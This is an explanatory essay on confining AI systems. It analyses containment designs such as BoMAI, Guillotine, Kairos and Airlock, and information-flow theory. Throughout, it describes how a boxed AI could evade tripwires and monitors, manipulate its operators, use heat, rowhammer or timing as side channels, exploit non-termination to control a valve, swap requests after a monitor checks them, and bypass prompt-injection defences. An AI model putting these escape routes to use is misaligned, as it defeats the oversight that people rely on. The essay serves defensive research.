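A question-answering AI can try to manipulate the person who reads its answers, and it will do so better if it understands people. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) therefore discusses limits on what such an AI knows as well as on what it can do. Babcock and colleagues likewise expect AI development to create new kinds of sensitive information, including facts developers should keep from the AI and facts it could use for social engineering. They also want to hide the details of the tripwires, because an AI that knows where the tripwires are can avoid them.

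Keeping an AI ignorant makes it less useful. Chalmers (2010) proposed confining advanced AI systems to simulated worlds until people understood how they behave. But Fox, citing Chalmers, notes that complete imprisonment denies the AI all information about the real world, so it cannot help with any real problem. Fox would let in at least some relevant facts, such as those in an introductory physics textbook. Every such fact helps the AI with its work, but some also help it infer who built it and how to influence those people.

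Inconvenience can weaken security as well. Babcock and colleagues worry that researchers will reach the limits of what a container lets them do, and that someone will then break a critical protection to get around a limitation. MIRI expects developers to experiment on networked computers so that they can get their work done. It distinguishes light, medium and heavy containment. Light containment is for people who will use the software only if it does not get in their way, and heavy containment is for cases that require a provable guarantee. One heavy option, which MIRI attributes to Yampolskiy, is to ask the AI a small number of multiple-choice questions, so that its output is only a few bits and leaves no room for hidden messages or tricks. This limits outward flow without limiting what the AI may know.

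The case for keeping an AI ignorant therefore seems strongest for facts that are useful in an attack but not in its work, such as the position of the tripwires. The case is much weaker for human psychology, because an AI may need that knowledge to write a clear explanation or advise a patient.

### A box that removes the motive

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) use an inward restriction to make sure that their AI has nothing to gain from influencing the outside world, rather than to keep it ignorant.

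The BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence) design puts an AI in a sealed room with a human operator, who talks to it and gives it rewards. The AI works in episodes and is myopic in that it tries to maximize only the current episode's rewards. The operator can leave at any time, but opening the door ends the episode.

An ordinary AI might benefit from power over the world through a loop in which its words affect the operator, the operator affects the world, and the world affects the AI's reward. The box breaks this loop because opening the door ends the episode, and nothing the operator then does outside on the AI's behalf can raise that episode's rewards. The AI can still earn reward by giving answers the operator likes.

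The sealed room only delays the AI's influence on the outside world until that influence can no longer affect the AI's reward. Once outside, the operator may act on everything the AI has said, which is the point of building the AI. In terms of noninterference, the source is the outside world during an episode and the sink is the reward for that episode. The physical part of the guarantee therefore restricts inward flow, although its purpose is to prevent harmful influence.

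The guarantee also depends on the AI's goal, whereas a noninterference theorem about a hostile AI does not. An AI with a goal outside the room could accept a low reward and use the operator as a messenger. Even an AI that cares only about reward could be wrong about where its reward comes from. BoMAI learns a model of its surroundings, and in that model, later events outside the room might affect the current reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter reduce this danger by favoring models that need little memory, on the assumption that modeling the outside world takes more memory than modeling only the room. Under this and other assumptions, they prove that the AI becomes unambitious in the limit, meaning that it does not seek power over the world. The proof does not bound how long this takes.

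### What three recent designs stop

AI agents usually work with files and network connections, so they can't be completely sealed off. Two incidents in 2026 show that the flow that matters most for them is outward, from the agents to the world. One was the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) cites among cases of agents compromising infrastructure far outside their task. In the other, AI agents reached a Medicare portal, which was outward flow even if information also came back.

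In *GUILLOTINE*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose a box for AI systems that might threaten humanity's survival. The box is a hypervisor, a layer that runs other software and controls its access to the machine. The AI and the hypervisor run on separate processor cores with separate memory, and all the AI's inputs and outputs must pass through ports that the hypervisor controls. To use the network, the AI leaves a request in a small shared area of memory, and the hypervisor examines it and handles the network communication itself.

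Guillotine has six levels of isolation. At the lowest, the AI may receive any input and send any output within these arrangements. Higher levels restrict the ports, close them, cut the power, damage the cables and finally destroy the building's equipment by fire, flood or other means. Five of seven administrators must agree to relax the isolation, but three are enough to tighten it, partly to defend against an AI that has won over some of them.

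Guillotine's outward guarantee is that the hypervisor can see and stop everything that leaves through a port, but the guarantee does not specify which outputs it should stop. Mickens and colleagues leave the definition of rogue behavior to a detector that they treat as a black box and count among the parts that everyone has to trust. They also restrict inward flow to keep the AI from learning how its box works and using that knowledge to escape. They distinguish their project from earlier work on the theft of weights. Guillotine is a design proposal, and they report no tests of a working version.

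Kairos does have a prototype, and it addresses a more ordinary threat, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message and an agent reads and follows them. As with the poisoned coding agent, influence passes from an outsider to the AI and then to the world. Kairos blocks the second step, from the AI to the world. The agent runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separated from the real one, and a monitor outside it inspects everything that crosses the boundary. Official tools and scripts the agent writes itself are treated alike, because both appear at the boundary as operations on files or the network.

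Hempel and colleagues give three guarantees, which hold even if the agent is entirely hostile:

- Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

The monitor can block outward flow, but it does not block content that arrives. It can refuse a request to fetch a web page because the request is itself an outward effect. The monitor records which content came from trusted sources and which content is sensitive, and it uses these records when the agent later tries to act. The integrity check requires the values that control the action, such as an address or a command, to match values from trusted sources. The confidentiality check requires any sensitive data to be cleared for its destination. If the action passes both checks and no explicit rule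 forbids it, the monitor allows it. A human or a language model decides doubtful cases.

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with hidden attacks, Kairos reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks when there was no attack. Hempel and colleagues also tested a strict version that refused every doubtful case. This version was no more secure, within the variation between runs, and the agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks. The tests used simulated tools connected to the monitor by an adapter, so they evaluated the rules for releasing actions but not the isolation of the virtual machine.

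They also provide little information about an AI with plans of its own. The check on values assumes that the agent does not disguise where a value came from, for example by encoding it. Hempel and colleagues state that only the three guarantees hold against an agent that does. Even a match with no disguised values falls short of noninterference, because the agent still chooses among the permitted actions, as an AI does under Moon and Varshney's policies.

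In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) worry more that the barrier around the agent could fail. They assume that an agent may take over its whole operating system and may have help from the host computer. Their design uses two virtual machines, which the hardware isolates from each other and from the host. The agent runs in one, and the other handles all its access to files and the network. A user lists the network addresses the agent may contact and the files it may read or write.

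Airlock's address list restricts outward flow, and its file list restricts flow in both directions because it covers reading as well as writing. The agent gets only fake passwords and access keys, and the second machine substitutes the real ones in requests to approved addresses. Hiding the real ones doesn't make the agent less useful, because it needs only the access they provide. The second machine also keeps a log that the agent cannot alter, and it opens each new secure web connection only after storing a record of it in an outside ledger.

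Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, denial of service and misuse of remote services that the agent has permission to use. An agent allowed to contact a code-sharing website can therefore post harmful code there. They also state that Airlock does not eliminate timing signals and other covert channels. The prototype made 12 agent tasks take 7% longer on average. It ran on a board that only imitates the intended hardware, because no commercial processor with the necessary features was available.

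The table compares the three designs by aim.

| Aim | Guillotine | Kairos | Airlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | Can inspect and cut every port, but needs a detector to say when | Holds every effect until release, but excludes escape from the virtual machine and covert channels | Allows only listed addresses and files, but excludes misuse of what it allows |
| No learning | Hides how the box works | Tracks what arrives without blocking it | Withholds unlisted files and real passwords |
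| No theft | Leaves the topic to other work | Not an aim | Not an aim |
| No tampering | Uses hardware that shows signs of interference | Lets attackers' text in and checks what the agent does next | Keeps the host from altering traffic between the two machines |

Kairos and Airlock also differ from the classic picture of a boxed AI in that the language model can run on its provider's computers, while the box contains the agent's tools and the software that connects them to the model. Hempel and colleagues treat the link to the provider as internal to the agent. Their monitor logs the traffic but always lets it through, because they assume the provider does not work with the attacker. Someone who distrusts the model itself would want to run it inside the box, which Hempel and colleagues say would make this assumption unnecessary. While the model runs outside the box, the box cannot protect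 its weights from theft.

None of the three designs closes the channel that Yudkowsky used in his role-plays. Hempel and colleagues exclude from their scope harm caused solely by the text of an agent's reply, and Abdollahi and colleagues exclude whether what an agent writes is correct. Guillotine's hypervisor can inspect a reply before a human reads it, but it depends on the detector to flag a dangerous one.

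## Side channels, timing and halting in each direction

The guarantees of Kairos and Airlock don't cover covert channels, and Guillotine's covers only what leaves through a port. All three run on hardware whose power use, heat and timing can act as side channels. Whether anyone can close such channels depends on which way the information flows.

### What a program can learn about its surroundings

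Security engineers commonly say that side channels are inevitable. In the forum post *Side-channels*, the author accepts this for information leaving a computer, but argues that it is possible to stop a program inside the computer from learning about the world outside. The argument has four premises, the first of them implicit:

1. A program can learn a fact only if the fact makes a difference to the program's computation.
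2. If the program is a deterministic function, its inputs settle every step of the computation.
3. The machine computes the function correctly.
4. The inputs carry no information about the fact.

The program therefore cannot learn the fact, because its computation would be the same if the fact were different. For example, it would run the same steps whether the room was hot or cold. This is noninterference with the machine's surroundings as the source and the AI's computation as the sink. At most, the AI could infer that whoever runs it has a certain amount of computing power, and the author doubts even that, since an optimizing compiler might skip some of the work.

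The box should therefore give the AI error-correcting memory and no clock, network access, randomness or other source of nondeterminism. The training data should also be just as likely in a universe with different physics, where creatures quite unlike humans had built the AI. Games of Go that an AI plays against itself meet this condition, but large collections of web pages don't, so the argument offers little for language models, which are trained on text about psychology and virology.

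Nothing comparable protects information on its way out. An eavesdropper can use a precise clock, a sensitive microphone or a magnetic sensor, because everything that happens inside a computer tends to radiate information in all directions. The author considers distance the best defense but an imperfect one, because a distant recipient of an answer can still observe its timing.

This asymmetry is unfortunate for anyone who fears an AI's influence. The side channels that careful engineering can close are the ones leading into the box, and closing them only keeps the AI ignorant. The author mentions that an attacker inside a mathematical function can exert influence by affecting the function's output, or perhaps by making it too hard to compute. Heat is another possible means of influence, because a program that can choose what to compute can also choose how much heat its processor gives off.

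### Rounding, faults and improvised clocks

Several commenters doubted that even the inward direction can be closed.

One objection is that rounding errors can reveal details of the hardware to an AI. Computers round fractions, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. If each of eight processor cores adds up an eighth of a list, the rounding errors in the total reveal how the machine divided the work. An AI might collect such clues, identify the type of processor and guess how to attack it. The author replies that computer builders in many possible worlds would naturally choose binary fractions, and that the box should filter out details that vary between manufacturers. The commenter answers that each design choice still reveals a few bits of information.

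The commenter seems right about the bits, but they come from the function the machine computes, which includes the rounding rules, and not from a side channel. Two machines with the same rules go through the same steps, however else they differ, so the AI learns only about the arithmetic. The conclusion has to exclude facts the designer built into the function.

Another objection is that real machines make mistakes. Cosmic rays flip bits in memory, and error correction reduces these faults but doesn't eliminate them. The author agrees, but cites a US government study that found between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours in large computing clusters. Training GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, took roughly 1 to 3 million device-hours. At those rates, the expected number of faults is between 0.0002 and 0.06 for the whole run, and between 0.02 and 6 for a run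 a hundred times as large. Each fault would also be close to random, so the AI could learn almost nothing about life on Earth from it.

This reply works for faults that happen by chance, but an AI might provoke faults deliberately. Spectre, a class of attacks on processors, lets code in a web page read memory outside its sandbox, typically by measuring how long operations take. The author says that such attacks need timers, shared memory or some other nondeterministic feature, and would be "robustly impossible" without them. A commenter finds this circular, since banning all nondeterminism does prevent the attack, but it leaves open whether anyone can ban all of it on a real processor.

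The commenter suggests that a program might improvise a clock using rowhammer, an attack in which a program writes to one part of memory so often that bits flip in a neighboring part. The effect probably depends on how fast the writes come, so a program could insert an instruction between them and estimate the instruction's duration by counting the rounds needed to flip a bit. The commenter does not claim that this exact attack would work. The author cites blockchain contracts, programs that many computers must run with identical results, as evidence that full determinism is practical, but concedes that standard sandboxes do not provide it and that graphics processors would need extra work. Blockchains show that ordinary programs can run deterministically, but not that determinism would hold against a program designed to break it.

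### Heat, power and the protected list

Under the confidentiality reading of noninterference, a physical effect counts only if the adversary observes it, whereas under the integrity reading it counts if it reaches something the box is supposed to protect, whether or not anyone notices.

The 131-B2, a wartime cipher machine, illustrates the confidentiality reading. It encrypted American military messages with one-time pads, a method proven to give perfect secrecy. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* recounts how, in 1943, a researcher at Bell Labs noticed by chance that an oscilloscope far across the laboratory showed spikes whenever the machine was working. The spikes matched the secret message. Attempts to suppress the signal failed, so the Signal Corps told users to control the area within about 30 meters of the machine. That distance may have been too short, but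 the idea was sound, because the signal reveals nothing if no spy receives it.

Guards around the building would not stop a boxed AI from influencing equipment inside it. Suppose the AI shares a room with a computer that controls a valve. The AI computes as hard as it can, the room heats up, and the valve controller shuts down. The AI has stopped the valve from working, even though nobody has received a message. The table compares the readings for three physical effects, treating the AI's activity as secret in the confidentiality column.

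| Effect of the AI's activity | Confidentiality reading | Integrity reading |
|---|---|---|
| Radio signal with no spy in range | No violation | Violation only if it disturbs something protected |
| Heat that shuts down the valve controller, unseen by any spy | No violation | Violation |
| Power use that a spy reads from the electricity meter | Violation | Violation only if the meter is protected |

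The integrity reading would be impossible to satisfy if the sink were the whole physical world, because any AI that can vary its workload can vary the temperature of the air outside the building. The owner therefore needs a protected list, a finite and explicit statement of the things the AI must not affect. It might include the valve controller, the tripwires' settings and the monitoring system's power supply.

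In Goguen and Meseguer's model, the *out* function serves as this list. *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic* (Soloviev, Balliu and Guanciale, 2023) instead specifies which variables each agent may influence and requires every other variable in the program to be unaffected by that agent. This is safer because a forgotten variable stays protected, but it is possible only because a program has a known set of variables. Nobody has an inventory of the physical world, so the owner of a box must list what to protect, and anything left off the list is unprotected. Confidentiality proofs have a similar weakness because they assume that the designer knows what a spy can measure.

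The wording of each entry matters too. If the list includes the valve controller's temperature, the AI will violate noninterference whenever it works harder. If the list includes only the controller's commands to the valve, good cooling can prevent the violation by keeping the controller within its working range, where its commands do not depend on the AI even though its temperature does. The list should also specify whether timing counts. For a valve, this means specifying whether the AI must not affect when the valve closes, or only whether it closes. In the basic model used by Soloviev and colleagues, agents can see that a variable has changed but not how long the change took, so a modeler who cares about time has to add a clock as another variable.

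### Halting as a slow leak

A program that never finishes can also carry information, and most practical tools ignore this. The simplest form of termination-insensitive noninterference requires only that if two runs have the same public inputs and both halt, their public results are the same. In the function notation, *f*(*a*, *b*) and *f*(*a*′, *b*) must have the same *d* whenever both exist.

Termination-insensitive noninterference accepts a program that loops forever if a secret number is 0 and otherwise sets a public variable to 0, because every run that finishes gives the same public result. Someone who notices that the program has hung learns that the secret is 0, but researchers often excused this as a leak of at most one bit per run. Ignoring this leak also makes programs far easier to check, because a tool doesn't have to prove that every loop ends.

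*Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, 2008) showed that a program that produces output as it runs can leak more than one bit by failing to terminate. Its example program counts up from 0, publishes each number and enters an endless loop when it reaches the secret, so the last number published is the secret. Three established tools, Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner, accept such a program because the counting does not depend on the secret and the endless loop publishes nothing.

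They then worked out exactly how much protection remains. For deterministic programs with output, termination-insensitive noninterference means that all runs with the same public inputs follow the same list of outputs, though some may stop earlier than others. The secret can affect only how far along the list a run gets. Someone who waits for *t* outputs can therefore distinguish at most *t* + 1 cases: the program stopped after some number of outputs from 0 to *t* − 1, or it reached *t*. A secret of *N* bits has 2^*N* possible values, so learning it with certainty requires *t* to be at least 2^*N* − 1. If all values are equally likely, watching *t* outputs improves the chance of a correct guess by at most *t*/2^*N*.

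The attacker can do no better than try the possible secrets one after another, which is fast for short secrets. In a test on a 3 GHz machine, Askarov and colleagues leaked a 32-bit number in under 6 seconds. They estimated that a credit card number, at about 50 bits, would take 18.5 days, and that a 128-bit encryption key would be infeasible to leak. Under the confidentiality reading, the excuse therefore holds if the secrets are long enough.

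### An AI that decides whether the valve closes

This repair does not carry over to integrity. Suppose a valve is open and a trusted program has to close it after hearing from an AI. The AI's message is *a*:

`if a = 1 then (while true do skip); valve := closed`

A program closes a valve if the AI outputs 0, and loops forever with the valve open if the AI outputs 1. Termination-insensitive noninterference accepts this program because every run that finishes leaves the valve closed. Strict noninterference rejects it because the valve's position depends on the AI's output.

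The leak was tolerated because it involves only one bit, which is usually a small part of a secret. Here that bit is the entire decision, so the AI can keep the valve open by supplying a 1. Making secrets longer helped because an attacker had to find the right value among many, but an AI that supplies the value has nothing to search for.

The result about initial parts of a list also looks worse for integrity. Suppose a trusted program opens an inlet, fills a tank and closes the inlet, consulting the AI between steps. A termination-insensitive proof shows that the AI cannot change the steps or their order, but the AI may still be able to stop the program after any step. The proof is therefore enough only if the program can safely stop at any point. It might be enough for a program that prepares a report and sends it in one final step, but not for the tank program, which could stop with the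 inlet open.

The loop that causes this doesn't have to look suspicious. A careful programmer might ask the AI for a reading between 0 and 100, repeat the request until the answer is in range, and only then close the valve. The check is meant to keep out bad data, but it lets an AI keep the valve open by always answering 101. Crashes have the same effect. Askarov and colleagues replaced the endless loop with code that exhausted the program's memory stack, and the tools' analysis did not flag that either.

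*Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification* (Bay and Askarov, 2020) describes a common compromise. Untrusted code calls for the strong condition, which counts any effect on a program's progress as interference, while the weaker one can be acceptable for code trusted not to exploit termination aggressively. In the valve example, the code is not malicious, but the AI exploits it through the data alone. The compromise is therefore unsafe under the integrity reading unless someone has also checked that the AI's data cannot stop the code.

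A valve that never closes could be called a failure of availability, which security engineers usually treat separately from integrity. Li and colleagues show that the same formula covers both: data from an undependable source must not affect output that has to be dependable. Their definition assumes a fixed upper limit on the program's running time, which they admit real systems seldom have. They also point out that hardware and power supplies matter much more for availability than for the other properties. Whether the failure is classed as one of integrity or availability makes little difference to the owner of a box, because the AI decided whether the valve closed.

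According to Askarov and colleagues, enforcing the strong condition requires either a difficult proof that the relevant loops end or a drastic rule, such as banning loops that depend on secrets. The equivalent for a box would be to ban trusted loops whose length depends on the AI. The valve program could ask three times, wait up to ten seconds for each answer and then close the valve regardless. The AI could then no longer keep the valve open indefinitely, but it could still choose when the valve closes within the half minute. If timing is on the protected list, the program has to close the valve at the same moment in every run, for example after 30 seconds. *Timing- and Termination-Sensitive Secure Information Flow* (2011) likewise treats timing and termination as channels through which untrusted data can violate integrity. Often the easiest solution is to close the valve before consulting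 the AI.

### Choosing among permitted outcomes

A proof can also go wrong by allowing several outcomes. In Clarkson and Schneider's loose design example, a programmer can build a leaky system from a specification that permits more than one result. When the source is an AI, the choice among those results can happen while the system runs.

Suppose two trusted programs run at the same time, and one opens the valve while the other closes it. Whichever finishes last determines the valve's position. A proof shows that both positions are possible whatever the AI does, so the set of possible outcomes does not depend on the AI. But if the AI shares a processor with the two programs, it may be able to slow one of them down by using the processor heavily at the right moment, and so select the outcome without changing the set.

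Under the confidentiality reading, such a proof gives some protection. If every secret could have led to an open valve, a spy who sees it open cannot rule out any secret, although some may now be more likely than before. The proof gives no similar protection under the integrity reading, because a flood does the same damage even if the valve might have closed.

Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, notices the same problem with answers. If people ask a boxed AI to solve a problem with several valid solutions, and a filter passes only valid ones, the AI can influence them by choosing which solution to give, even though the filter's rule does not depend on the AI. Christiano therefore prefers problems with a single answer that a program can verify. Even then, the AI can decide whether to answer. A filter that passes either the only correct answer or nothing satisfies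 termination-insensitive noninterference with the AI as the source, but it leaves the AI the same choice as the valve program did.

The remedy for trusted programs is to remove the choice, so two programs that set the same valve should run in a fixed order, preferably on a processor the AI does not share. If a system needs random choices, the proof should show that the probability of each outcome is the same whatever the AI does, which is stronger than showing that each outcome remains possible.

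### Running the AI under encryption

Christiano's main proposal would use a confidentiality tool, fully homomorphic encryption, to control the AI's influence. Anyone can encrypt data with a public key, and a computer can calculate with that data without decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, and only the holder of a secret key can read it. Craig Gentry had recently shown how to do this, assuming that a certain mathematical problem is too hard for any computer to solve in practice.

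The normal purpose is privacy. Magri, Marsh and Gebheim (2026), in *Meeting in the Middle*, discuss this kind of encryption for AI services in the cloud, where customers may not want the provider to see what they send. The source is then the customer's data, and the sink is what the provider observes. Christiano puts the AI itself in the place of the customer's data:

1. The operators encrypt the AI's code and run it in encrypted form, along with any information it needs.
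2. The AI writes an answer, which is also encrypted, and the operators destroy the AI.
3. A checking program tests the answer under encryption, and the operators decrypt only its verdict, a single bit.
4. If the verdict is favorable, the operators decrypt a result. Otherwise they decrypt nothing more.

In the original version, the answer is the code of a second AI, and the check certifies that the AI is friendly. The operators then run this AI under encryption and decrypt only its output.

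Christiano's security argument is a proof by contradiction. Suppose running the encrypted AI affected the world in a way that a practical test could detect. The same test would then distinguish the encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program. But good encryption makes it impossible to tell apart two encrypted programs of the same length without the key. So if the encryption is good, the effect cannot exist.

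This confidentiality theorem, in which the AI's code is the secret, also gives integrity. If the encrypted AI could cause a flood that a harmless program would not, anyone could break the encryption by watching for floods. The processor still gives off heat but handles only numbers that look random to anyone without the key, so the AI cannot use the heat to send a signal or shut down a valve controller. At this stage the owner doesn't need a protected list, because the theorem covers every effect that a practical test could detect.

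One commenter suggested that the AI could get around the theorem by spelling out a message in the pattern of its branches, the points where a program chooses between instructions. Christiano answered that an observer without the key cannot even tell whether the AI has given up. Another commenter suggested that the AI could encrypt random data with the public key until some of the encrypted text happened to form a readable message. Christiano replied that the encryption adds fresh random numbers each time, so as long as those numbers stay secret, the AI cannot predict what its encrypted data will look like.

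The secret key is a more serious difficulty, since somebody must eventually use it. Christiano acknowledges that computations with the key can leak it through radiation, and suggests that a quantum computer might prevent this. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* proposes a quantum scheme that does not rely on any unproven assumption about hard problems. But the wartime machine also had a proof of perfect secrecy, and the paper gives a superintelligence a 95% chance of finding a flaw even in a box that thousands of cryptographers had approved. That figure is a personal guess with no calculation behind it, but the general point is sound, because a proof about encrypted numbers does not cover the machine that decrypts them.

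Speed is another obstacle. *The pragmatic side of cryptographically boxing AI* estimates that homomorphic encryption makes computation 1,000 to 1,000,000 times slower, and that multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes about 9 seconds. Its author hopes that several breakthroughs could reduce the slowdown to 10 to 100 times at best, and adds that whoever held the keys to a powerful AI would be dangerously powerful. Magri and colleagues report that AI services currently rely mainly on protected areas of ordinary processors, which have their own side channels.

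Christiano appears to have cooled on the idea. A commenter on *AI safety bounty for practical homomorphic encryption* who refers to the 2010 post as his own doubts that even a tenfold slowdown would be acceptable. He expects widely deployed AI systems to cause trouble well before side channels from a tightly restricted AI become important. He recalls being amused by "encryption protecting us from the data instead of the other way around".

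Encryption makes stolen weights useless without the key, but it does not keep the AI ignorant or prevent tampering, which are other aims of a box. Christiano would give the AI all the information it wants, and the scheme is designed to let a computer without the key carry out operations on the encrypted program.

The largest gap is the answer that the operators decrypt, because the theorem covers only what happens without the key and does not limit how a decrypted message affects its reader. Christiano's sequel, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, imagines the AI as a hostile genie in a bottle that can speak only through a filter its owner designs. In the comments on the 2010 post, Christiano defended the encryption and said the scheme's weak point was the test that decides what to release.

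## When the AI is untrusted code, not untrusted data

In the valve examples, trusted code received a number from an AI as data. An AI can also be part of the code. A company might run a program an AI wrote, or give an AI one step of a calculation, such as adding up a column of trusted figures. Li and colleagues showed that noninterference still protects secrets here but guarantees nothing about the results the untrusted code returns.

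### Right labels on a wrong answer

If a type checker has confirmed that an untrusted program's public output does not depend on a secret it handles, the program can garble the secret without endangering its confidentiality. Li and colleagues compare this to shredding a sheet of paper with secrets on it, which only makes them harder to read. But garbling trusted data destroys its integrity, even if no untrusted data reaches it.

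One of their examples is a method called `add`. It takes two integers, *a* and *b*, both labeled trusted, and returns *a* + *b*, also labeled trusted. The label is correct because the result depends only on trusted data. An attacker who supplies the method could change the sum to *a* − *b*, or to *a* − *a*, which is always 0. The result still depends only on trusted data, so the type checker accepts these versions too.

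In the other example, a program uses a class named `Evil` to store a file handle, the number the program uses to refer to an open file. One method stores the handle and another returns it later. The attacker's version stores the handle minus itself, so the program always gets back 0, labeled as trusted. The program may then read or overwrite the wrong file.

The attacker in these examples wrote the code but supplies no input. In the function form, *f*(*a*, *b*) = (*c*, *d*), the untrusted input *a* is empty. Noninterference requires *d* to stay the same when *a* changes, and an empty *a* cannot change, so every program passes. An AI that is the program and receives only trusted inputs therefore satisfies noninterference whatever it computes. In Li and colleagues' terms, the property controls how data flows but not how a program manipulates it.

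The formula is the same under both readings, and the duality between them only swaps the labels on inputs and outputs. The program itself has no label, so both readings ignore the influence of whoever chose it. This weakens only the integrity guarantee, because the owner wants to exclude that influence, while the choice of program is not the secret that confidentiality needs to protect.

This mistake is easy to make with a language model, because the weights are data and the software that runs them may be short and trustworthy. A laboratory could label the weights as trusted because it trained them itself and nobody has tampered with them. A checker would then label every answer to a trusted question as trusted too, although nobody has shown that any of the answers are right.

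### Requiring the same output for every possible AI

Li and colleagues' repair is to treat untrusted code as an untrusted input channel, so that everything it returns carries an untrusted label. For a box, this means making the AI an argument of the function. Write

*box*(*p*, *b*) = (*c*, *d*),

where *p* is the AI's program, including its weights and any random numbers it uses, and *b* is everything trusted, including the question. As before, *d* is the protected output and *c* is whatever the AI may affect. Noninterference now requires that for every *b*, and for every two programs *p* and *p*′, the results *box*(*p*, *b*) and *box*(*p*′, *b*) have the same *d*.

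This condition is not vacuous. It rejects the `add` example if the sum is protected, because one version returns *a* + *b* and another returns 0. But it also rejects almost everything else:

1. Let *p*′ be a program that does nothing, and let *e*(*b*) be the protected output when it runs.
2. The condition applies to *p*′ and any other AI *p*, so the protected output with *p* is also *e*(*b*).
3. The value *e*(*b*) does not depend on *p*.

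The owner could therefore get the same protected output by running the box with no AI in it. That output is the same whether the AI produces a brilliant proof or a page of nonsense. This follows directly from Goguen and Meseguer's purge test.

The conclusion still holds if the condition is required only for some AIs, as long as one of them does nothing useful. The owner could avoid it only by first proving that every permitted AI computes the right answer. Li and colleagues class this as program correctness, a separate kind of integrity, and in 2003 they considered it too expensive for wide use.

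An AI can still save time without affecting the protected output. Suppose a trusted program needs the prime factors of a large number. It asks the AI, checks that the suggested factors are prime and multiply to the right number, and factors the number itself if the check fails or no answer comes within a minute. The program gets the same result whatever the AI does, because a number has only one set of prime factors, but a good AI may save hours. This works only if the trusted program could have done the job alone. If the time of the answer is also protected, the program must hold back a quick answer until the slow method would have finished, so the AI no longer saves any time.

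### What the AI can write, and when

The phrase "every possible AI" does not specify how much access each AI has. Soloviev and colleagues describe attackers by the variables they can write and the times at which they can write them. Their example is a program in which *u* is untrusted and *t* is trusted:

`u := 0; t := u`

| What the attacker can do | Effect on *t* |
|---|---|
| Set *u* before the program starts | None, because the program overwrites *u* with 0 |
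| Change *u* at any time | *t* takes the attacker's value if *u* changes between the two assignments |
| Insert code into marked holes in the program | Depends on where the holes are and what the code can write |

Soloviev and colleagues' basic model allows the attacker to influence only the initial state. They show that it can also express code insertion, which looks like a much greater power. Suppose the program has a hole between the two assignments. The modeler adds a new variable *h*, which the attacker can write before the program starts, and fills the hole with an interpreter that runs the contents of *h* as code. If *h* contains `u := 7`, *t* ends up as 7, and if *h* is empty, *t* ends up as 0. The trusted variable depends on an untrusted one, so the ordinary test detects the problem. This generalizes Li and colleagues' repair, since it turns the attacker's code into data.

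An AI that exchanges messages with a program while it runs also fits the basic model. Soloviev and colleagues cite a result by Clark and Hunt that input streams are enough to represent any interactive strategy in deterministic interactive systems. The analyst can therefore treat the AI's messages as a list that existed before the program started.

With shared memory, however, a monitor may check a request that the AI can still change, then read it again to carry it out. The AI can replace a harmless request with a harmful one between the check and the second reading, just as an attacker can change *u* between the two assignments. In a design like Guillotine, where the AI leaves its requests in a shared area, the hypervisor can prevent this by copying each request to private memory before checking it. A proof that assumes the AI writes its requests only once does not cover a monitor that skips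 the copy.

### Capability and permission

Soloviev and colleagues express integrity in modal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for ideas such as "eventually" and "possibly". Writing *cap* for what the attacker is able to change and *perm* for what it is permitted to change, their formula is

⟨*cap*⟩ ◇ *φ* ⇒ ◇ ⟨*perm*⟩ *φ*.

The symbol ◇ means "now or at some later point in the run", ⟨*cap*⟩ means "after some change the attacker is able to make", and ⟨*perm*⟩ means "after some change the attacker is permitted to make". The formula must hold in every state and for every statement *φ* that stays true once it becomes true, such as "*t* was 1 after the first step". On the left, the attacker acts and then waits for the system to make *φ* true. On the right, the attacker waits until a permitted change is enough to make *φ* true. Integrity holds if whatever the attacker can achieve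 by acting and then waiting, it could also achieve by waiting and then making a permitted change.

The one-line program `t := u`, with both variables starting at 0, shows how the formula detects a violation. If the attacker sets *u* to 1 and waits, *t* is 1 after the first step. If the attacker had only waited, *t* would have stayed at 0, and the attacker's permission to change *u* would not have let it change that value. The formula's left side is true and its right side is false, so the program violates integrity.

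The capability and the permission differ because an attacker's early action can have lasting effects on its own variables. In the basic model, the attacker can change *u* only before the start, but *u* may differ for the whole run without harming anything trusted. If a specification used the capability for both, the harmless program `u := u + 1` would fail. The attacker can make *u* equal 2 after the first step by setting it to 1 at the start, but if it waits, it has no capability left to do so. If the specification used the permission for both, the attacker could rewrite *u* throughout the run, so `u := 0; t := u` would fail. Rejecting that program is right when *u* is memory the AI shares with a trusted program, but wrong when *u* is a message the AI sends once.

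A box's hardware and software determine the AI's capability, while the box's owner decides the permission. If the owner permitted everything the AI could bring about, any box would satisfy the formula. Endorsement enlarges the permission without changing the capability.

Soloviev and colleagues prove that, for programs, a version of the formula that ignores endless loops is equivalent to the usual comparison of two runs, so the formula does not weaken noninterference. An owner who wants to use an AI's work in a protected place therefore needs a different kind of guarantee.

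### Invariants and certified procedures

Li and colleagues suggest adding invariants, conditions on data that every step must preserve. Let *good*(*x*) be a test that a computer can carry out on a value *x*. A program *f* preserves the invariant if, for every *a*, *good*(*a*) implies *good*(*f*(*a*)). If nobody can prove this about *f*, a trusted program can put a check around it:

- *g*(*a*) = *f*(*a*) if *good*(*f*(*a*)) is true.
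- *g*(*a*) = *b* otherwise, where *b* is some value known to be good.

If a variable must stay between 1 and 10 and *f* returns 11, *g* might return 1 instead or report an error. If *b* is the original value *a*, the step works like a database transaction, which either makes an acceptable change or leaves everything as it was.

If an AI replaces *f*, the result of *g* can still depend on the AI's work, but it is good whatever the AI computes. The AI must act only by returning a value, and *g* needs a time limit in case the AI never returns one. Noninterference would allow only one protected output for each *b*, while an invariant allows any output from a set of good values. If only one value is good, the two requirements are the same.

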